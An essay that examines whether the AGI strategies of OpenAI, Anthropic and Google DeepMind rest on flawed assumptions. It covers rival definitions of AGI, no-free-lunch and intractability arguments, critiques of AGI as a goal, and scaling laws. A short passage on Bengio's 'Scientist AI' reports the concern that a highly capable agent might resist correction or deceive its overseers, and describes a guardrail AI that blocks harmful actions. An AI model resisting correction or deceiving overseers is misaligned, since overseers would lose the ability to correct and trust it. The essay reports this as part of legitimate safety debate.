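# Do the AGI strategies of the major AI companies rest on flawed assumptions?

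## How the leading AI companies plan to reach general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all aim to build it. They define it differently, which matters to the dispute, but they pursue it in similar ways. They train a very large neural network on writing and other data made by people, improve it by trial and error on tasks that a computer can score, and repeat this with more computing power and better methods.

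Several well-known researchers think this approach rests on a mistake, though they disagree about what the mistake is. They include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks; Richard Sutton, who helped found the study of learning by trial and error; François Chollet, who designs puzzles that test how machines handle unfamiliar problems; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left; and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. If they are right, further spending on the present approach will produce better products but not AGI. Developers answer that scale, with continued changes to design and training, is enough.

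### From predicting text to doing a job

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It calculates these probabilities using its parameters, usually many billions of numbers whose values are set during training.

Pretraining is the first and most general stage. The training program feeds the network a passage from a vast body of mostly human-made data and calculates a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.69 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens. Nearly all the large models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published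 in 2017, in which the computation at each point in a text can draw on every earlier point.

Suppose developers want a model to repair a calendar program that gives wrong dates in leap years. After pretraining, the model can already continue code plausibly, because its data included a great deal of code and discussions of code. But it reproduces a common error about as readily as a correct repair, and it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. The model attempts many repairs, a computer tests each one, and the training program makes the successful attempts more probable and the failures less so. This requires a reliable way to score attempts but no written-out correct answer, which is why so much of this work uses checkable tasks such as formal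 proofs and code with tests.

Reinforcement learning used to be a small addition to pretraining. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop up to and past human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, have begun to match or overtake general pretraining in their use of computing power. Calling a current model a predictor of internet text therefore leaves out what may be the more compute-intensive part of its training. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, OpenAI similarly credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.

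Developers normally freeze a model's parameters after training and then release it. Test-time compute and the harness can still raise its performance. Test-time compute is the computing power used while the model works on a problem. It lets the model write out a long chain of reasoning, try several solutions and compare them before it answers. The harness is the software that gives the model memory, tools and instructions. If the model is fixing a calendar program, for example, it can output a command to open the code, and the harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the text the model is processing. The model then proposes a change, the harness runs the tests and returns any error messages, and this repeats until the tests pass. The harness can also save notes for the next session. Anything the model learns this way stays in the current text or in those notes, and its parameters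 don't change.

### Three views of what is missing

People who argue about whether "scaling" will lead to AGI are often arguing about different claims. The scale-alone view is that enlarging present systems is enough, without new methods. The scale-plus-improvement view is that scale is enough if developers also keep changing the architecture and training within the present approach. The new-paradigm view is that AGI needs a fundamentally different architecture or way of learning.

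Researchers inside the companies do not generally argue that scale alone is enough. Genewein and colleagues, who include DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, describe the full approach, with reinforcement learning, test-time compute, retrieval and tools, and report a "relatively broad consensus that this is insufficient to reach human-level AGI". They offer no survey, so this is best read as the judgment of well-placed insiders. They list what is missing as a way to handle nearly unlimited amounts of context, continual learning (acquiring lasting knowledge and skill during use, without losing what was learned before), and robust decision-making in interactive environments, where they find current models still struggle.

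Whether this admission helps the critics depends on how Genewein and colleagues distinguish an evolution of the current paradigm from a paradigm shift. They call a change an evolution if a large and active research community is already pursuing it with frontier models. They count all the ingredients just listed as evolutions and expect some of them to be necessary for AGI. A paradigm shift is more drastic, such as a completely new architecture or optimization procedure. Their examples include networks of spiking artificial neurons on brain-like chips, analog computing, and pretraining by reinforcement learning instead of prediction. They think such shifts are likely to come only when evolving the present approach has reached its limit, and that forecasting them is nearly impossible.

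If the boundary between the current paradigm and a new one depends partly on how many researchers are working on an idea with large models, an idea can cross it without changing if the big laboratories take it up. One example is the world model, an internal representation of how an environment works that a system can use to predict the effects of actions. Genewein and colleagues list explicit representations of world models among possible paradigm shifts, but they also discuss robust internal world models as a research direction within the current paradigm. If a laboratory added a world model to a transformer and the result reached AGI, LeCun could fairly say that he had been right about what was missing, and the laboratory could fairly say that its approach had worked.

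The scale-alone view does not describe even the past decade very well, because a good deal of the growth that people call scaling comes from better methods. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a method needs to reach a given level of performance, improves about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". They attribute most of the improvement in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes, and less of it to a few breakthroughs such as the transformer.

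There is also a theoretical case for staying within the current paradigm, based on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that earns the highest expected reward averaged over every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. No computer can run AIXI exactly. But Genewein and colleagues cite results suggesting that its predictor could handle most of AIXI's task, and they treat pretraining on internet-scale data as a rough, resource-limited approximation of that predictor. Developers would still have to add planning and search, which is roughly what reinforcement learning, test-time compute and harnesses are for. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the present paradigm could perhaps go well beyond human level without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. That caution seems right, because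 an ideal with unlimited computing power is weak evidence of what a company can achieve with the data, chips and money it has.

Much public criticism of the companies targets the scale-alone view, and much of it succeeds. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind both expect to change their models, so a proof that no larger copy of today's models would be an AGI would do little to weaken their position. To refute the scale-plus-improvement view, a critic has to show that some necessary ability cannot come from any modification the developers are likely to make. That is much harder, partly because the view is vague. If it allows any improvement that someone can describe as an evolution, it risks being empty. It can be tested only when it is broken into particular claims about what training can and cannot produce.

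### What company leaders say

The companies' leaders differ over how much is still missing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, comes closest to the view that scale alone is enough. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic inputs: computing power, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, and an objective that can keep scaling. This is not quite a claim that size is sufficient, because choosing the data and the objective is a large part of what Anthropic's researchers do.

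Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has put more weight on discovery. He said in December 2025 that developers must push scaling as far as it will go, since it will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it, but that he suspected one or two more big breakthroughs would be needed. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, expects the remaining advances to be smaller and more numerous. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later called this statement spiritual, not literal. He said AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though he did not think it needed a big one. techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reproduces the exchange.

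Altman also thinks OpenAI's enormous bet on computing power has succeeded. In *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of his appearance on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, 龙 reports Altman's recollection that cloud companies, chipmakers and energy suppliers at first called OpenAI crazy, and presents the bet as having been too small. In the same conversation, Altman said that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model was near the threshold.

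OpenAI has quickly moved up its predicted dates for AGI. In September 2025, Altman told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if 2030 came without models able to do things that people cannot (Fortune, 2025). By August 2026, he said OpenAI might have an AGI-level system for internal use before the end of the year. ZN.ua's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*, a Ukrainian report of the remark, noted that OpenAI was facing executive departures and security problems and had lost its lead over competitors. An OpenAI executive put the company 80% of the way to AGI, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*. That figure is hard to interpret, since the last 20% may be the hardest. When GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the new model met the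 definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

These statements come from people who sell the product and need to raise a great deal of money. Outside forecasts are later, though they too have moved closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, found that some leaders of frontier laboratories expected AGI within one to four years, while prediction markets and models based on computing trends gave central estimates in the 2030s. In the most recent large survey of AI researchers available to the review, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous survey. Genewein and colleagues think AGI may come within a decade or less, but also that the current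 paradigm may reach its natural limits by 2030.

OpenAI has also committed to automating AI research, which may be the most important part of its plan. The Decoder reported that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a roadmap that called for a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. On September 29, 2026, Altman announced that the company had met the first goal (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). The second goal has softened slightly. In *Built for broad benefit*, a June statement of the company's plans, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". They still expect AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

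### Eight assumptions behind the strategy

The strategy rests on eight claims. The companies depend on some more than others, and the plan could still work if one proved false. For instance, if models turn out to need a kind of lasting memory they lack, developers can try to add it, and if human researchers cannot see how, automated ones might. A false claim would do more harm if it also left developers less able to fix the problem. For example, AI systems that did well only on familiar problems would be poor at inventing methods that might overcome that limitation.

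1. AGI is a coherent and attainable goal. There is something definite enough to aim at in the phrase "general intelligence", and machines can have it.

2. More computing power keeps yielding more capability, at a price the companies can pay. The main evidence is a set of scaling laws, empirical formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power.

3. Prediction can teach a model how the world works. To predict text and other data well enough, a network has to form a usable world model, and does not merely collect patterns of words.

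4. Human data is a good starting point, and reinforcement learning can take a model beyond it. Developers have little choice about trying, since Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

5. The models can handle novelty. Their generalization, meaning their performance on cases that differ from those seen in training, is good enough for the unfamiliar problems that general intelligence has to cope with, or will become so.

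6. Developers can add learning after release, or memory can replace it. A model with frozen parameters may manage with long contexts, saved notes and retrieval, and if it cannot, some method of updating it during use will work without erasing older skills.

7. Success on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Skills that a model gains from proofs and tested code will help it in jobs where nobody can score the result automatically, such as managing people or choosing which question to study.

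8. AI can help find whatever is missing. Models that speed up AI research would make it easier to repair a failure in any of the other assumptions. Genewein and colleagues warn that such a loop could stall if the means of evaluating new ideas do not improve as fast as the supply of them.

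## Whether general intelligence is a coherent and attainable goal

The companies' strategies depend on AGI being both a coherent idea and possible to build. Some critics think the idea is confused, or that AGI can't be built. Others accept that it might be built but want researchers to pursue a different goal. The strength of these objections depends on what AGI means, and the definitions in use differ more than they seem to.

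### Rival definitions

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind usually define it in terms of a range of cognitive tasks instead. Genewein and colleagues count a system as AGI if it roughly matches the median person on most of them.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a much broader measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), one that makes no reference to people. An agent's score is

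Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, V(μ) is the reward the agent can expect to earn there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simpler environments count for more. One that takes 100 bits to describe has about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 110. The ideal agent AIXI has, by definition, the highest possible score. No program can calculate the score exactly, only approach it in the limit, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

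Is a system an AGI if it proves major theorems but cannot learn to drive from a few dozen hours of practice, as a teenager can?

Neither fact does much to settle whether the system meets OpenAI's definition, which requires it to outperform people at most paid work. Mathematicians and drivers do only a small part of that work. The reason the system can't learn to drive matters more. If it has trouble only with cars, it might still outperform people in most jobs. But if it can't learn unfamiliar skills quickly, it will struggle in nearly every workplace, because new employees learn by doing.

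A definition based on cognitive tasks allows less unevenness in ability. Brilliant mathematical proofs can't make up for performing below the median person in many other areas. Poor driving counts as a failure only if driving is a cognitive task rather than a physical skill, which the definition leaves out. Genewein and colleagues expect any real AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already are. They think these models lack generality.

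Failing to drive would barely lower the system's score on Legg and Hutter's measure. The measure gives less weight to environments that take longer programs to simulate, and a program that simulates a real city's traffic must be very long. The same is true of nearly any single human job. Genewein and colleagues use the measure only as a loose guide. They suggest that one could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest, but someone would then have to choose those tasks, and much of the formula's appeal was that it avoided this choice.

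*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that can do a task from systems that can learn to do it, and the example also depends on this distinction. If engineers trained the theorem prover on millions of recorded miles and it then drove well, it would pass a test of what it can do but fail a test of how fast it learns. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, would rate it low whether or not it drove well.

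Well-informed people can therefore look at the same models and disagree about whether AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it did. The philosopher David Danks and three co-authors made a similar case in *Nature* in 2026, calling the conclusion "straightforward" once comparisons are fair and biases in favor of humans are set aside. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Patrick Lin objected that, on a quick look, their argument seemed to depend on behaviorism, the view that intelligence is a matter of behavior alone. That would be a serious problem for a claim about minds, but it is less of a problem for a claim about AGI, which the companies deliberately define by performance alone.

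In January 2026, months before Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, Hassabis told an audience at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" it, Fortune (2026) reported. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini program, thinks he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but he now finds them unable to learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder. Some of this change comes from people raising the standard as machines meet it. But learning from experience was always part of what people meant by general intelligence, though they could easily overlook it until machines did so much else well without it.

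Commercial interests have also shaped the definition of AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to recognize AGI only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Even a theorem prover would meet that criterion if it could generate enough profit. OpenAI has since relied less on the term. When Altman published new principles for the company in April 2026, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described a shift in focus from a future AGI to present concerns.

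### Whether people are generally intelligent

LeCun thinks "general" is the wrong word even for human intelligence. The usual reasons for using it are that an educated adult can do a wide variety of things and that people can specialize in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues call this reasoning circular, because the variety looks complete only to someone who takes human activities as the standard.

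Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at what survival required. Walking feels easy to people but is hard for machines, and the reverse is true of chess, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he plays far worse than programs that are not especially hard to write. The researchers conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. They argue that people feel general because they don't see their own blind spots.

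Goldfeder and colleagues reject most definitions of AGI. They argue that OpenAI's definition covers only some tasks, so it isn't general, and that nobody could assess it without testing an ever-growing list of jobs. Hassabis's definition, a system that can do nearly any cognitive task people can, leaves out physical skills. The researchers instead propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

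Much of this is an objection to terminology. They reply that the name of a field's goal matters, because researchers who mistake human abilities for general ones may settle for imitating people. That is a reasonable worry about some research, but OpenAI's definition doesn't call for imitation. The goal they propose is also harder to reach than AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it, because it requires exceeding people at every task. And they don't say how to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful, so their goal has some of the vagueness they criticize.

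### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem. In the form that applies to learning, all algorithms do equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged over every possible problem, with each weighted equally.

Suppose each case has three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible cases, and a rule labels each case 0 or 1. There are 2^8 = 256 such rules. A learner sees the labels of seven cases and has to guess the eighth. Exactly two rules fit these labels, and they give opposite answers for the last case. If all 256 rules are equally likely, any method of guessing is right half the time, including one that always picks the less plausible answer.

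The argument depends entirely on treating the rules as equally likely. With 20 features instead of three, a table listing the label of every case takes 2^20 bits, or about a million. Fewer than one table in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the table itself, because there aren't enough short descriptions. So almost every problem in the average is noise that no person or machine could learn. The problems people care about have patterns. Objects persist, neighboring points in a photograph tend to have similar colors, and sentences follow a grammar. An algorithm that favors such patterns can do better than other algorithms on many real problems at once, while doing worse only on problems that don't arise in practice.

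Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a good model exists for any particular computable function, and that whether machines can learn by induction depends on what the universe happens to be like. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence makes an assumption about this by giving simpler environments more weight, which they justify by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification but welcomes their idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments. Developers need only the narrower assumption that the problems they want to solve have structure that their methods can find, and the success of machine learning so far is good evidence that many do.

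Goldfeder and colleagues make a more practical version of the argument that doesn't depend on averaging over noise. A system has finite energy and computing power, so the more tasks it has to cover, the less it can devote to each. They doubt that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either. This is plausible for the very best performance on a single task, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, shows what specialization can achieve. But they acknowledge that learning one task can help with another when the two share structure, and that a single large model can send different inputs to different specialized parts. A system built that way could be much worse than AlphaFold at protein folding and still be an AGI.

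In a public reply in December 2025, Hassabis wrote that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted, as The Decoder reported, that any finite system has to specialize to some degree around the problems it is learning, but he called brains "extremely general". He meant that a brain, like a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of each, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

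Hassabis is right that LeCun holds AGI to a standard that no finite thing could meet. But Hassabis's own standard is too easy. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, and nobody thinks a laptop is generally intelligent. Human intelligence impresses people because a person can, with modest time and data, become competent at a very large number of things that evolution never prepared anyone for, such as organic chemistry and driving. That ability lies between the two standards, and neither man denies that people have it. Their disagreement about the word "general" gives the companies little reason to change course, though the companies' models may lack the speed of learning that LeCun emphasizes.

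### A proof that AGI is intractable

A stronger claim comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argue that AGI is possible in principle but that learning it from data is intractable, which means that the time required grows so quickly with the complexity of the problem that no real computer could keep up. They imagine an engineer who tries to build a human-like AI under very favorable conditions:

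- Human cognition is a form of computation, so some program that behaves like a person exists.
- The engineer can collect perfect data. Each sample pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of up to *n* bits, with something a person might do in it.
- She can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The program it produces must fit within a fixed amount of memory.
- She succeeds if, with more than negligible probability, she finds a program *A* that does slightly better than guessing: Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

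In the last condition, *B* is the set of all possible behaviors and *B*ₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*, so |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the chance that a random guess is human-like. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*.

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Someone receives data with yes-or-no labels and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true. If the engineer had a fast learning method that met the conditions above, she could run it on this data several times and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If one beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if none did, she could be nearly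 certain that no perfect program existed. She would have solved an intractable problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learning method can exist.

They conclude from this that any AI developed in the next few decades is so unlikely to resemble a human mind that it will be at best a "decoy", whose likeness to people will disappear under rigorous testing.

Guerzhoy found a serious gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They introduce the data as records of human behavior, but their proof allows data from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. They need this freedom because the labels in Perfect-vs-Chance have no connection with human behavior. They showed that no fast method can learn every such distribution, but this doesn't imply that human behavior is one of the distributions that cannot be learned. Human chess moves, for example, obey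 the rules of chess, and a learner can exploit that.

He illustrates the problem by replacing human behavior with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would prove that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, even though a neural network did so in 2012. It would also prove that no computer can learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Van Rooij and colleagues say they have established a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, but they have not, because they gave the engineer perfect data while also demanding success on every distribution, which makes the task harder.

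Guerzhoy thinks repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical definition of human-like behavior and an account of inductive bias, the patterns a learning method favors before it sees any data. Another approach would be to find a part of human behavior that is provably hard to learn, such as carrying out complicated algorithms. But people usually do that with pen and paper, and learning might become much easier if the data included their intermediate steps. Guerzhoy argues that nobody has proved human cognition unlearnable, but doesn't claim to have shown that it is learnable.

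I would add nothing to his objection if the companies wanted a copy of the human mind, but they don't.

A system that performed as well as people but behaved quite differently would still be an AGI by their definitions, and the theorem would not apply to it.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behavior no model can capture, and because intelligence has to operate in open-ended, non-ergodic environments, where past data can be a poor guide to what happens next. But people cope with the same environments without an exact model of them. To show that machines cannot, Landgrebe and Smith would need to explain why brains can form useful approximations and computers cannot.

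### Objections to AGI as a goal

The arguments so far concern whether AGI is feasible or makes sense as a goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that it is an undesirable goal because pursuing it makes researchers worse at choosing what to work on. They don't say that AGI is impossible, and they decline to define it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six traps in treating AGI as the goal of AI research. The shared term creates an illusion of consensus. Its vagueness encourages bad science, since nobody can refute a claim that has no precise meaning. Researchers present the goal as purely technical, although it involves political and ethical choices. Incentives and luck lead them to adopt goals with little merit, such as top scores on popular benchmarks. They postpone deciding what a system is for because it is supposed to be able to do anything, a problem the paper calls "generality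 debt". The people and disciplines that AGI would affect have little say in the matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose pursuing many specific goals and involving more people in setting them.

Researchers could keep the goal and define it better, for instance by dividing AGI into levels. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that this might help, but they think a single unifying goal conflicts with pluralism and that the term is now too hyped to rescue. Generality debt is a real problem, because it is hard to test a product under normal operating conditions if its makers say it is for everything. But general models have turned out to be useful for specific purposes that their developers did not have to choose in advance. Genewein and colleagues' examples include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security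 flaws in the Linux kernel. A field that had funded only specific goals might have taken longer to learn that general models can do such work.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes a more political argument. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. If AGI is about to solve climate change, for example, the emissions from data centers seem acceptable and the political work of cutting emissions seems less urgent. The institute also thinks the promise of AGI gives governments an excuse not to deal with the harms of existing systems and sustains investment in computing infrastructure, which benefits the few companies that already control it.

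All this could be true even if AGI were close, and some of it would then matter more. But the institute mixes it with doubts about feasibility that have held up less well. It endorses the view that AI can only reflect, compress and remix what people have made, which is hard to reconcile with the new mathematical proofs that models have since produced. It also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. That result is mainly evidence against the view that scaling alone will be enough.

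Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, objects for almost the opposite reason. He takes seriously the prospect of AI that surpasses people, and he thinks the mistake is to make it an agent, a system that pursues goals by acting in the world. An agent more capable than people might resist correction or deceive its overseers to reach its goals. Since 2025, Bengio has advocated a "Scientist AI" instead, which would develop explanations of what it observes and answer questions with calibrated probabilities, but would have no goals of its own. It could help researchers and act as a guardrail. For the latter, it would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

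The Scientist AI that Bengio proposes would not be an AGI by OpenAI's definition, however much it knew, because it would not be highly autonomous. The AI Now Institute argues that warnings about existential risk help the industry by making flawed systems look all-powerful. Bengio and the institute both want the companies to change direction, but they disagree about how capable the technology will become.

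Bengio's proposed system would be hard to keep non-agentic. A developer could write software that repeatedly asks a sufficiently good question-answering system which action would best achieve some goal, then carries out the answers. Developers also have a commercial reason to do this, because customers who want work done pay for agents. Bengio's proposal therefore depends on someone working out how to train a non-agentic system, and on developers, or the governments that regulate them, agreeing not to turn it into an agent.

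## Whether more computing power keeps producing more capable models

The argument for betting on computing power is older than today's chatbots. In his March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, programs built on researchers' own understanding of a problem repeatedly lost to simpler methods that made better use of computers as these became cheaper. He called the lesson bitter because researchers wanted their own insight to matter more. Chess programmers spent years trying to encode the insight of strong players, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through an enormous number of possible moves. In speech recognition, statistical models trained on many recordings overtook hand-written rules. Sutton identified search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving as computation grows.

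Developers of language models often cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", though Sutton himself thinks these models rely too heavily on human knowledge. The essay also only partly supports them. Sutton compared kinds of methods over decades, and a method can outperform every alternative and still level off far short of AGI. A new architecture that made better use of computing power would fit the essay's lesson just as well. Developers needed measurements to claim that one particular method would keep improving, and they had some within a year of the essay's publication.

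### What the scaling laws predict

In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of widely varying sizes and measured each one's loss, the average penalty −log p on text it had not seen. When neither the model's size nor the amount of data held it back, the loss followed a simple formula:

L ≈ k · C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and k is a constant. Using ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. To halve the loss, a developer needs 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the computing power.

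Both sides of the dispute can use this result. The curve was smooth over a very wide range, so developers could forecast a large model's loss from those of smaller models before paying to train it. But each further 11% cut in loss takes ten times as much computing power as the one before.

Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been dividing their computing power badly. They fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

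L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the loss formula gives 1.99. With about the same computing power, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a lower loss of 1.94, and it beat Gopher on most tests. The 2020 study had advised developers to use most of any increase in computing power for larger models, while Hoffmann and colleagues advised them to increase model size and training data in equal proportion.

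The number 1.69 is a floor on the loss, because even the best model can't predict every word of a text, such as the name of a newly introduced character. The simple power law must therefore fail eventually. With ten times the computing power, split evenly between size and data, Chinchilla's total loss would fall by only about 4%, but its distance from the floor would shrink by about 29%. A developer couldn't tell from either percentage what the better model could do.

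### What a lower loss is worth

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand determines whether an argument is valid, and a new model raises the probability of the correct token there from 1% to 50% while predicting everything else as before. Its average loss falls by about 0.004, a reduction that a model could also achieve by getting slightly better at predicting punctuation.

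The relationship is even less regular for long tasks. A model with a 99% chance of getting each step right has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 steps without error. At 99.9% per step, its chance rises to about 61%. A small improvement in prediction could therefore give a model a major new ability or make no noticeable difference.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures that illustrate the problem. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and it gives the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. This means the typical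 probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Nobody in 2022 could have predicted from those percentages that a model at 47% would produce new mathematics.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7. He may be right, but he has no formula for predicting abilities from loss. A scaling law also can't show that any given loss is low enough for AGI. If general intelligence requires something that better prediction doesn't supply, such as the ability to learn on the job and retain what was learned, loss could keep falling exactly as forecast and the resulting model would still lack it.

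### Forecasts of a wall

Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. He described the scaling laws as observations that might stop holding, and argued that they didn't measure comprehension, which he said machines lacked. The title was wrong as a forecast about capability, because GPT-4 came out a year later and did much better than its predecessor on a wide range of tests. Marcus was more accurate when he predicted that several companies would match GPT-4 in 2024 and that no GPT-5 that far surpassed it would come out that year.

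Late in 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than the company had hoped. Marcus saw these reports as confirmation that language models had reached diminishing returns. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was expensive to run, and within months OpenAI stopped offering it to software developers. GPT-5, released in August, disappointed many people who had expected a large improvement. In November 2025, Sutskever described the years up to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said a new age of research was beginning, this time with very big computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. His deeper worry was that models generalize much worse than people.

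Doubters were right that pretraining was bringing little improvement, but they were wrong to infer that models would stop getting better. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's own figures, its pretrained models hardly got better at prediction in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Yet *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best score on the group's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before.

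Pretraining then started to improve again. Cotra and Denain of METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, concluded in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining had not plateaued.

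A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and previously unused computing power. If so, the flat stretch would reflect trouble at one company rather than a limit of the method, and the steep stretch would not last. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but it fits what Brockman said at the time about two years of research coming to fruition.

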